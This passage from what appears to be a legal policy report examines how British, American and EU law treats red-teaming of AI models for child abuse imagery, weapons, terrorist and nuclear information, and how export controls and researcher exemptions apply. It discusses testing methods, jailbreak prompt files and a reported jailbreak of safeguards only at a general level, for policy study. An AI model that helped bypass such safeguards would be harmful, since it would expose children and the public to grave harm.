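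English courts have treated downloading a picture as "making" it, so generating one with a prompt almost certainly qualifies. When it welcomed the plan to authorise testers, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed, warned that testers could commit an offence by creating illegal images inadvertently (IWF, 2025). This slightly overstates the risk. The Court of Appeal held in 2002 that making must be deliberate, and that the person must know the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child. That ruling might help someone testing how a model handles adult nudity, but it could not help someone testing for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because they are trying to find out whether the model will make it. Prosecutors could still charge an attempt if the model refuses.

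Developers also take a legal risk if they do not test. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) argues that providing a generative model can expose developers, researchers and company representatives to criminal liability for what users make with it. Checking what the model will produce is the obvious way to reduce that risk.

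### Testing by proxy

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, says in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that most companies have relied on "indirect and imperfect methods".

One method is to test for the relevant abilities separately. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, suggests that a model that can depict children and can also depict nude adults can probably combine the two, an idea called compositionality. A tester can check the first ability with ordinary pictures and the second with adult ones, without making anything illegal. But this provides little evidence about safeguards, since a model may have both abilities and still reliably refuse to combine them.

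Developers who remove most pictures of children from a model's training data cannot assume that the model has lost the ability to depict them. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports preliminary results from Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and her colleagues. They automatically filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as images of children, but the model could still produce a harmless combination that included the concept, such as a child wearing glasses.

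Text-only checks avoid creating images. A company can switch off its image generator, send hostile prompts and record which ones the filter blocks. This does not test the generator, so if a prompt gets through, the tester does not know whether the model would have produced an illegal image. Outsiders usually cannot switch off the generator, so they need the company's help to run these checks. Some text is also illegal. In Britain, for example, it is an offence to possess a guide to abusing children.

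Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of a file with the fingerprints of known illegal images. British border officers can scan a phone against a police database in about 15 seconds, but the UK Government acknowledges that the scan misses material not yet in the database. A newly generated image has no fingerprint in the database, so hash matching works much better for cleaning training data than for checking what a model generates.

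Regulators have recognised this limitation. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) describes rules that the regulator Ofcom finalised in November. If Parliament approves them, large platforms will have to check publicly shared content for CSAM that nobody has fingerprinted. Software that recognises new material could also save a tester from looking at a model's output, but it would not remove the legal problem, because the image would already exist by then.

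Some developers send material to a partner that is legally allowed to store and review it. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that when his team's own models perform badly, it must wait for feedback from such partners, which slows the work. Thorn would do more red teaming itself if it knew which parts were legally risky.

### Britain's older defences

British law has had narrow exemptions to its ban on CSAM for decades, though AISI describes creating or possessing it as illegal "in all contexts". The exemption most useful to researchers covers possessing CSAM but not making it.

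| Act | Main defence for a tester to consider | What the tester must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Possessing an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child | Legitimate reason | A genuine reason for having it |
| Possessing a prohibited drawing or other non-photographic image of a child | Legitimate reason | A genuine reason for having it |
| Making an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child | Prevention, detection or investigation of crime, or criminal proceedings | That making it was necessary for that purpose |

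In 2000 the High Court considered what counts as a legitimate reason in a case about a university lecturer who said he had kept such images for research. The judges treated this as a question of fact, in which a court should ask whether the accused was a genuine researcher who had no alternative to having the material, and may be sceptical of the claim. Prosecutors could argue that a model tester did have an alternative, because a proxy was available.

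Even a tester who won that argument would have a defence only to possession. For the offence of making, the tester would have to use the crime-prevention defence, which lets police officers copy a suspect's files and gives some protection to people outside the police whose work involves finding and reporting the material. A tester could argue that closing a loophole in a model prevents later crimes. No court is known to have decided whether such a general aim is enough, or whether the making must relate to a particular crime. Intelligence bodies and Ofcom have separate defences.

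The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* describes companies as "legally blocked" from testing or facing "significant legal risk". The second description is more accurate because the defence is untested. In a November 2025 House of Lords debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Home Office minister Lord Hanson said that testers who created illegal images could be liable to prosecution.

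### The ban on image-generators

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a new offence of making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or possessing, supplying or offering to supply one. The maximum sentence is five years. The government is targeting people who train ordinary models further on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sometimes sell the results.

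The UK Government has promised that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The wording mostly supports this, because a general-purpose model may be capable of producing illegal images without anyone having made or adapted it for that use. Testers are less clearly protected, because a researcher who fine-tunes an open model to see how easily its safeguards fail has arguably adapted it to produce illegal images. The offence covers a "thing" made or adapted for that use, and "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", so even a file of jailbreak prompts written to obtain such images might count.

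The accused must prove any of these defences:

- they received the tool without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time (for possession only);
- they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was (for possession and supply);
- they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world;
- they belonged to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, Britain's three intelligence agencies, and acted for the agency's functions;
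- they worked for or assisted Ofcom and acted for its online safety functions.

The third defence is somewhat easier to meet than the equivalent for making images, because the accused must prove a purpose but not that the act was necessary. A researcher who holds a suspicious model to study how offenders built it has a reasonable argument for this defence. But if the researcher runs the model, any image it produces would fall under the 1978 Act and its stricter test.

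Separate provisions protect internet services that only carry or temporarily store other people's data. A website that hosts models is also protected if it did not know a user had uploaded an image generator and removes it promptly on finding out. Directors and managers can be personally liable if their company commits the offence with their consent or connivance.

### How authorised testing would work

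Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised people a defence. The defence covers activities carried out "in the course of, or in connection with" testing whether someone may have made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether people may be able to use it to do so. An authorised tester could therefore examine an ordinary chatbot before its release, as well as a tool seized from an offender.

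The phrase "in connection with" probably covers storing the results and showing them to colleagues, subject to the regulations. It is less clear whether the phrase covers using the images to train a better filter. Repeating a test after a repair should qualify, because the tester is again checking whether the technology can produce the material.

The rest of section 111 leaves most of the design to ministers:

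- **Conditions.** The regulations can set them, or the Secretary of State can decide them for each authorisation.
- **Changes.** Ministers can be given power to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation.
- **Penalties.** The regulations can create offences for breaking a condition, punishable only by a fine.
- **Fees.** Testers may have to pay the government's costs, which include processing authorisations and checking compliance.
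- **Consultation.** Ministers must consult the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters those nations control.

Section 111 does not specify what happens to a tester who breaks a condition. If the breach only leads to a fine, a tester who makes an honest mistake keeps the defence. If it also removes the defence, someone who stores a file on the wrong server could face prosecution for making the image, which carries up to ten years in prison. The American copyright exemption for security research had a rule similar to the second until 2021. Section 111 also does not specify who must prove that a test stayed within its authorisation.

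Section 112 lists the offences to which the defence can apply. For England and Wales they include:

| Material | Listed offences |
|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse images | Making, distributing or possessing indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs; possessing prohibited non-photographic images; the new image-generator offence |
| Text and other publications | Publishing obscene articles; sending indecent messages over a public network; possessing a manual on abusing children |
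| Extreme pornography | Possessing extreme pornographic images; possessing or publishing pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation |
| Intimate images of adults | Sharing them; creating a fake one or asking someone to create it |

The original bill covered testing only for child sexual abuse images. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that the government had widened it to include advice on grooming, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. That makes the testing power relevant to text chatbots as well as image models.

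The case for an exemption is weaker for intimate images of adults than for images of children. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought the offences of creating and requesting fake intimate images of adults into force on 6 February 2026, and both offences require a lack of consent. A tester can therefore use photographs of adult volunteers who have agreed to the experiment, which is not possible in a test involving children.

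The list in section 112 already has gaps. It leaves out the offences created by sections 106 and 107 of the same Act, which cover pornographic images of sex between relatives and of sexual activity with someone who is, or is pretending to be, under 16. Both sections include a legitimate-reason defence for possession and publication, and ministers can add the offences to the list by regulations.

### What is in force

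DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) records that the Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Sections 111 and 112 took effect two months later, on 29 June, under the commencement section of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 72 takes effect on a date that ministers choose, and it was not in force in late August.

Since 29 June, ministers have had the power to create a defence under section 111, but no defence exists until they use it. They are not known to have made any regulations under the section, and the government has not publicly named an authorised tester. A company that starts testing now would have no more protection than it had before the section came into force.

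Both houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, because the regulations would provide a defence to serious crimes and could create new offences. Ministers could then authorise individual testers without returning to Parliament. The UK Government justified this partly by the need to replace testers quickly, and described choosing them as essentially a contractual or regulatory process.

The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) gives AI developers and charities like the IWF as examples of bodies that ministers might authorise. AISI expects "a small number of organisations" to be authorised, and is working with the Home Office to consult on safeguards that would prevent leaks, limit the tests and protect researchers' wellbeing. The Act does not exclude universities, but an academic without an institution willing to pay fees and secure the material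 would be unlikely to be authorised. The Act does not give people who meet the conditions a right to authorisation.

A closed list of authorised testers helps to keep out impostors, as would the accreditation planned for British security researchers. But unless ministers authorise enough independent testers, the public may have to rely mainly on developers for evidence about their own models.

### The case for the power, and for requiring tests

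The government announced the power alongside IWF figures showing that reports of AI-generated CSAM rose from 199 in January to October 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Each report is a web page on which the IWF confirmed at least one illegal image or video. The number of AI images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, but the number in the most severe category rose from 2,621 to 3,086. The figures therefore show wider distribution and greater severity, despite the lower total.

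IWF (2026) found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. Video has grown even faster. According to the government's factsheet, the IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up more than 26,000% from the previous year.

These numbers are stronger evidence of the problem than for this solution, because they do not show how many images came from models whose developers would have tested them if the law had allowed it. As Mithani notes, offenders create many of the images with open-source models that anyone can download, and they can alter such models after release. AISI accepts that pre-release checks cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of models that people run on their own computers. The case is stronger for hosted models, because a developer who finds a weakness can fix it for every user.

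Testing remains voluntary under the Act. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the change but wanted testing to be compulsory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. An exemption removes one reason not to test, but a company may still prefer not to pay for tests that could produce embarrassing results. A duty to test would be hard to impose before ministers have authorised enough testers, because companies without authorisation would have to break the law to comply.

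Any such duty would also need a sensible measure of success. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* warns that a company may find more harmful outputs only because it tested more thoroughly or improved its detection. The Coalition represents technology companies, so it has an interest in making this point, but the point is right. A regulator who punished high counts would reward companies for looking less hard.

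### The United States

American law depends largely on what the image shows. In Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on child pornography made without real children. Federal law still covers sexual images of real children and images altered to show an identifiable child. A separate statute, section 1466A, also bans computer-generated images with no real child if they are obscene, as Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains. Pfefferkorn's *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024) examines the constitutional limits on prosecuting people over computer-generated images.

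A recent case has widened those limits slightly. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes the October 2026 decision of a federal appeals court in United States v. Anderegg. The court held that the First Amendment protects private possession at home of AI-generated abuse images that depict no real person and never leave the house. The ruling is of little use to testers because it concerns possession, while a tester also makes the image, normally at work and through a company's servers. A tester also cannot be sure beforehand that the model will not produce the likeness of a real child.

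Federal law has a narrow affirmative defence for people who possess fewer than three illegal images. They must act promptly and in good faith, show the images to nobody except law enforcement, and either take reasonable steps to destroy them or report them. The defence suits someone who comes across an image by accident. It does not cover producing images, and a tester who followed its conditions could not keep the evidence or let a colleague check it.

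Federal law also limits online companies' liability for reporting and preserving apparent CSAM, which they must report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know about it. A company that finds a user's illegal image can therefore handle it for those purposes, but the protection does not allow employees to generate new images to test a filter.

Congress has considered wider protection for companies that help the police. The U.S. Senate's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* would limit the liability of companies that store illegal sexual imagery for law enforcement. According to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, a company would need a contract with a police or prosecuting agency and would have to meet set security standards. The bill passed from the Senate to the House in May 2026. It would not cover model testing, but a law on testing could borrow its controls.

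Courts have been unwilling to create an exemption themselves. Larry Matthews, a radio journalist in Maryland, exchanged illegal images online and said he was researching a story. The trial judge refused to let him use that research as a First Amendment defence. Matthews pleaded guilty, kept the right to appeal and received 18 months in prison. In United States v. Matthews (2000), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction, ruling that the First Amendment did not permit a journalist to trade in the material for a news story.

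The ruling is a bad sign for researchers, because the court rejected a socially useful purpose as a defence without needing to decide whether Matthews was sincere. A tester could argue, though only after being charged, that their case is different if the model's image showed no real child, since much of the reason for banning trade in photographs is the harm to the children in them.

### Proposals for an American safe harbour

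Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, has argued for a narrow federal safe harbour for red teaming. She told Mithani that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders do not. She also suggested an executive order or a public "comfort letter" from the Justice Department, like its policy on good-faith security research, though a later administration could withdraw either. Companies could also make private agreements with the Department, but this would be impractical for a whole industry.

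Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it, to keep impostors from claiming the protection. That would cover developers but leave independent researchers unprotected.

Some states have already acted. Arkansas, for example, made an exception for adversarial testing in its law on possessing CSAM. A state cannot exempt anyone from federal law, so a tester in Arkansas still risks federal prosecution.

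Pfefferkorn renewed her call in January 2026 after Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of people without their consent. She urged Congress to hold immediate hearings on the scope of a safe harbour, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*. She wrote in a New York Times article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, that current law does not correctly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. Congress is not known to have passed a safe harbour. One obstacle she had described earlier is that some legislators see it as a favour to large technology companies that they would rather punish.

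### The European Union

The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to punish producing and possessing the material "without right". According to its preamble, this phrase lets states provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes. States could therefore exempt model testing, but a tester cannot rely on the preamble if national law contains no such defence. Germany's criminal code exempts some possession that serves only official or professional duties, which might help a researcher employed to do the work but not a hobbyist.

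The European Commission proposed a revised directive in 2024 that would bring AI-generated images more clearly within the ban. The proposal included an exception for public-interest organisations, such as hotlines that receive reports, that national authorities had authorised to handle the material. Such an exception protects people who analyse existing images, but it would need broader wording to protect someone who deliberately makes new ones. Like the 2011 directive, the revised one would take effect through each country's own law, so testers would still have to check the exemption country by country.

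### The example tester's third act

Act (c), checking whether a hosted model makes illegal sexual images, is the one act the university researcher should not carry out if the images would show children. In Britain, the researcher would have to rely on an untested claim that making the image was necessary to prevent crime. A legitimate reason would be a defence only to possessing the image, and the new power would not help without regulations and an authorisation covering the researcher or the university. In the United States, the researcher would have no statutory defence to making the image, and Matthews suggests that a constitutional defence would probably fail if the image showed a real child.

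Approval from a university ethics committee would help show good faith, but would not make the test legal. The company might not know about the approval. If its systems detected the image, it would have to report the account to NCMEC, and the police could receive the researcher's details with no sign that this was research.

The researcher can still test how the model handles adult images with consenting volunteers, or ask the company to run text-only checks with the image generator switched off. If a test meant for something else produces what looks like CSAM, the researcher should stop, make no copies and immediately get legal advice on reporting it. Saving the image as evidence could be a possession offence, even if it was produced by accident.

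## Which laws reach tests for weapons and attack capabilities?

Most weapons laws do not reach a tester who asks a model dangerous questions and stores the answers. The bans on biological and chemical weapons concern physical materials, and the American law on bomb-making instructions concerns people who pass them on. British terrorism law covers collecting the answers, but it has a defence for academic research. Nuclear secrets are a harder case because the law has no exemption for private testers. Export law can apply when a tester shares tools or findings with foreigners.

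### Weapons bans that depend on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban pathogens and toxic chemicals except for peaceful or protective purposes. The exceptions exist because vaccine developers need pathogens and many industries need toxic chemicals. They cover anyone with such a purpose, even without government accreditation.

American criminal law follows the treaties. *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (U.S. Code, 2013), section 175 of title 18, makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to develop, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". The current U.S. Code excludes "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes" from that phrase. A lesser offence, with a maximum of ten years, covers people who possess an agent of a type or in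 a quantity that no such purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors can use it against someone whose supposed research does not match what they possess, without proving that they planned an attack.

Similarly, under Section 229, a toxic chemical is not a chemical weapon if the person who has it intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or research, and its type and amount suit that purpose.

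A model's answer is probably outside both bans. The definition of a biological agent in the Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* covers microorganisms, viruses, infectious substances and biological products. Text describing a virus is none of these. Both statutes also punish some people who help others get weapons, and instructions could count as help. But a tester who gives the answers only to an expert for grading is not helping anyone make a weapon.

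If the evaluation moved into a laboratory, for example to test whether volunteers work better with a model's help, Section 175 would apply to any dangerous agent the volunteers handled. Its research exemption should protect a genuine experiment, but separate federal rules require laboratories to register before they hold the most dangerous pathogens, whatever their purpose. Evaluators can avoid most of these restrictions by using harmless organisms.

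### Laws on dangerous information

Section 842(p) of title 18 bans teaching people to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or distributing information on how to do so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), the ban applies only if the person sharing the information intends it to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one.

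Section 842(p) does not ban receiving information, so it does not cover a tester who collects a model's answers. Sending the answers to a colleague or publishing them would be distribution. A short Congressional Research Service summary of the law notes that courts have counted electronic sharing as distribution in other contexts, and that they might extend the ban to advice on obtaining ingredients. But a researcher who only suspects that some reader could misuse a paper has neither the intent nor the knowledge that the statute requires. The British ban on supplying hacking tools is stricter, because it applies to a supplier who believes that someone is likely to misuse them.

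Section 58 of the UK's *Terrorism Act 2000* applies at an earlier stage. It covers people who collect, record or possess information, including electronic records, likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 it has also covered viewing such information online. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person had a terrorist purpose.

English courts have limited the offence to information of practical use to a terrorist, so it should not cover vague or wrong answers from a model. But the answers that matter most to an evaluation are also the most likely to be covered, and the tester cannot know beforehand whether the model will give them.

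The accused has a defence under section 58 if they had a reasonable excuse. In 2019, Parliament amended the section to include academic research and journalism as reasonable excuses. Although section 58 requires the accused to "prove" the excuse, section 118 of the Act only requires them to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecutor must then disprove the excuse beyond reasonable doubt. A similar rule applies to American doctors under the Supreme Court's decision in Ruan.

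A university researcher with a written protocol is therefore well protected. A company's red team has less certain protection because its work may not count as academic. The statute's list of excuses is not exhaustive, so the team could argue that safety testing is also a reasonable excuse, but no known court has decided this. A hobbyist would find it harder to persuade a jury that their excuse was reasonable.

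Judges have not accepted every sincere motive as an excuse. In *R v F* (2007), as summarised by the LCCSA, the Court of Appeal ruled that a person could not excuse possessing such documents by saying they came from an effort to change an undemocratic regime. The article *(Un)reasonable excuses* argues that section 58 is so broad and vague that it needs a wider defence. It proposes asking whether the person was engaged in a lawful kind of activity, instead of whether their particular excuse was reasonable. That would help testers outside universities, who could point to model evaluation as an established kind of work.

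### Nuclear secrets

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is "restricted data" from the moment anyone creates it, even a student working from public sources. Other information usually becomes secret only when American officials classify it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that communicating or receiving restricted data is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to prevent a disclosure. The Act has no exception for private researchers who want to test a model.

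In 1979 the government used the Act against The Progressive, a magazine that planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on interviews and public information, but the government argued that combining certain concepts for the first time was dangerous. A judge temporarily blocked the article. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no appeals court ruled on it.

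Zhang and Henderson infer that a model's answer could be restricted data even if the model assembled it from public sources. They suggest that an open model's weights could also be restricted data if users could extract the secret from them. In their reading, the judge inferred the publisher's "reason to believe" from the danger of the information itself. If so, a tester's good intentions would help little.

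A temporary order in an unfinished case is weak evidence that a researcher would be convicted, especially since a prosecutor would have to prove the researcher's state of mind. But few universities would want to risk a prosecution. Testing is also difficult in practice, because a tester without access to secret information often cannot tell whether an answer is correct, and an expert who confirmed it might be disclosing restricted data.

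Developers have therefore turned to the government. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment.

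After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written so that the company could lawfully see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. The company did not want to hand over users' conversations, and the agency could not share everything it knew, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. It detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. In real use it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, which suggests the invented prompts were easier to classify than real ones.

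This arrangement lets a developer improve its safeguards without learning the secrets, but outsiders cannot repeat the tests. Zhang and Henderson add that informal contact with officials may work for a few large companies, while smaller developers need a clear process to get their models tested.

### How officials repaired an export rule

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on which exports of weapons and dual-use goods to control. In 2013 its members, then 41, added controls on systems that create, deliver or operate "intrusion software", and on the technical know-how for developing it. Intrusion software is, roughly, software that evades a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions. Each member then had to write the controls into its own law.

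The American draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required an export licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. It covered some products for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and unpublished research on flaws and how to exploit them. Officials would normally have refused a licence for anything that supported attacks on "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about. The bureau, which is the Commerce Department's export-control agency, admitted that it did not know what effect the draft would have and asked whether it would harm legitimate research.

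Learn Export Compliance describes a deluge of comments, many warning that the wording would discourage well-meaning researchers around the world. According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, security companies including Symantec and FireEye said the definition of intrusion software was broad enough to cover ordinary protective products. The control on know-how would also have covered proofs of concept, the short programs researchers write to show that a flaw is real. A researcher could have needed a licence to explain a flaw to the foreign company that had to fix it.

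The Commerce Department withdrew the draft, but the United States was still committed to the 2013 wording, so it had to persuade the other members to change it. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who took part in the renegotiation, wrote in The Hill that the group had wanted to prevent unintended consequences for internet defence. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) reports that the members agreed in December 2017 to add notes defining "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response".

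These exclusions covered know-how but not tools, so Moussouris was too optimistic in telling CyberScoop that researchers doing either would no longer have to worry about needing a licence to sell or share their tools abroad. American testers got similar relief for tools only when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) created an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The agency finalised it in May 2022 (KPMG, *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items*, 2022), more than eight years after the original agreement.

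| | 2015 draft | Rule since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Sending tools to private recipients | Licence needed everywhere except Canada | No licence for most countries; in countries of particular concern, only for disclosing flaws or responding to incidents |
| Sending tools to foreign governments | Licence needed everywhere except Canada | Licence generally needed for governments of countries of concern |
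| Explaining an unpublished exploit to the software's maker | Know-how controlled | Not controlled if the purpose is to fix the flaw |

The new exception does not cover exports to embargoed countries. It also does not cover exporters who know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's authorisation. An independent tester who sends a colleague a tool for an unauthorised test could therefore lose the exception, even if their motives are good.

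### Sharing evaluation results across borders

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) define vulnerability disclosure as sharing information about a flaw with those responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, for the purpose of resolving it. A tester who sends the details of an exploit to the affected company meets this definition, but one who sends them to another evaluator to compare models might not.

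Much of what model testers share is outside the controls, which do not cover exploits themselves or general descriptions of attackers' methods. A list of jailbreak prompts is unlikely to be intrusion software, since it makes a model answer a question and does not break into a computer. Unpublished software that has a model write exploits and then launches them is more likely to be controlled. The exception would normally let a tester send such software to a private laboratory in Britain, but sending it to one in China might require a licence.

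Published material is not subject to these regulations, and research that people intend to publish may also be exempt. This discourages caution in testing for dangerous capabilities, because a tester who publishes the scores but withholds the most harmful answers can bring those answers back under export control. The same regulations control some unpublished know-how for producing listed pathogens, and the exclusion for disclosing software flaws does not apply to it. Giving controlled know-how to a foreign colleague in the same American laboratory can also count as an export.

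### When access to the model becomes an export

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to the use of AI models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes an order of 12 June that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

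The order reportedly followed a warning from an American company that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the evidence as one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The company had an interest in playing the finding down, but Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported that more than 100 security experts also asked the government to lift the order. They argued that the models were not uniquely good at these tasks and that defenders needed them, much as researchers had objected to the 2015 draft.

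The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no code or technology changed hands. The firm also notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. One ground for the order concerned military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order covered every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

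If the department's theory is right, foreign testers could need a licence just to send prompts to an American model, and the exclusions for disclosing flaws would not help them get access. Government testers have already faced a less formal barrier. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AISI new models until American officials had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

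### The example tester's fourth act

Act (d), asking a hosted model for help with a pathogen, is probably lawful for the university researcher in both the United States and Britain. In the United States, asking for the information and storing it does not break the biological weapons law or section 842(p). In Britain, useful answers could fall under section 58, but the defence for academic research should protect the researcher. Although act (d) could do more harm than act (c), it is much safer legally because the law on child abuse images bans the material itself.

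The researcher should write down the purpose and method before starting, and store the answers where only the graders can see them. Publishing scores and a general account of the method carries little legal risk. Before giving the raw answers to a foreign colleague, the researcher should ask the university's export-control office whether they contain controlled know-how. The researcher should not extend the test to nuclear weapons design without an arrangement with the government.

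## Are exemptions abused, and how much research is lost without them?

No offender is known to have escaped conviction by posing as a researcher under one of the exemptions described so far, although nobody appears to have searched systematically for such cases. There is more evidence that the law deters researchers, but much of it comes from small surveys by groups that want the law changed.

### Offenders who claim to be researchers

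Anyone caught with illegal material or inside someone else's computer has an obvious reason to claim they were doing research. In the British case, the magistrate who heard the evidence rejected the lecturer's claim that he had kept indecent images of children for research. There is no known published count of how often the legitimate-reason defence succeeds. Reported cases would be a poor guide to how often exemptions are abused, because prosecutors tend not to charge people who have a convincing explanation, and an acquittal may mean that the accused really was a researcher.

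Openbaar Ministerie's *Jurisprudentie en praktijkvoorbeelden bij de OM-beleidsbrief Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2020), an annex to the Dutch prosecution service's policy on ethical hackers, gives more detail on how courts treat such claims in hacking cases. According to the annex, entering a computer without permission is a crime unless special circumstances justify it, and a court can weigh those circumstances only if the accused has explained what they meant to do. An impostor therefore has to give an account that investigators can compare with the computer's logs. The annex's first example of a failed claim is the case of Henk Krol, the politician who looked at more patients' records than he needed to.

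John Child, a criminal law professor who has worked with the CyberUp Campaign, told MPs that criminals were "very unlikely" to take advantage of a British defence (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witness*, 2026). He argued that they could not show they had acted in the public interest, and that Parliament could make the accused prove it against an objective standard. This is convincing for someone who sold data or demanded a ransom, but less so for an intruder whom the police catch before he has stolen anything, because his conduct so far may look just like a researcher's.

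The risk of abuse also depends on how an exemption is drafted. CyberUp Campaign's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill submission* (2026) proposes both a defence that the accused would have to prove and a change to the definition of unauthorised access. Under the new definition, access would not count as unauthorised if the person reasonably believed that the owner would have consented, had the owner known the circumstances and the reasons. Lack of authorisation is part of the offence, so the prosecutor would probably have to disprove that belief. An intruder with a plausible story might therefore gain more from the new definition than from the defence.

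### Extortion presented as a bug report

In November 2016 two men told Uber they had found a serious security flaw and wanted a large payment. They had already copied data on about 57 million passengers and drivers. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, arranged to pay them $100,000 in bitcoin through the company's bug bounty programme, which rewarded outsiders for reporting flaws. The men signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. At the time, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, was investigating Uber over an earlier breach. Uber disclosed the new breach a year later, under a different chief executive.

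The programme did not protect the intruders or Sullivan from conviction. The intruders pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiracy to commit extortion. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the Commission's investigation and concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction in 2025, rejecting his argument that the agreements retroactively authorised the intruders' access.

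Sullivan's case involved no statutory exemption, and the Justice Department's promise to good-faith researchers, which excludes extortion, did not exist until 2022. Sullivan misused the company's power to describe an intrusion as welcome. The case is therefore a better argument against letting a company alone decide who counts as a researcher than against exempting researchers from hacking law. Belgium and Portugal require researchers to notify a national cybersecurity centre as well as the owner, which makes it harder for a company to buy a researcher's silence.

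### Trusted professionals who turned to crime

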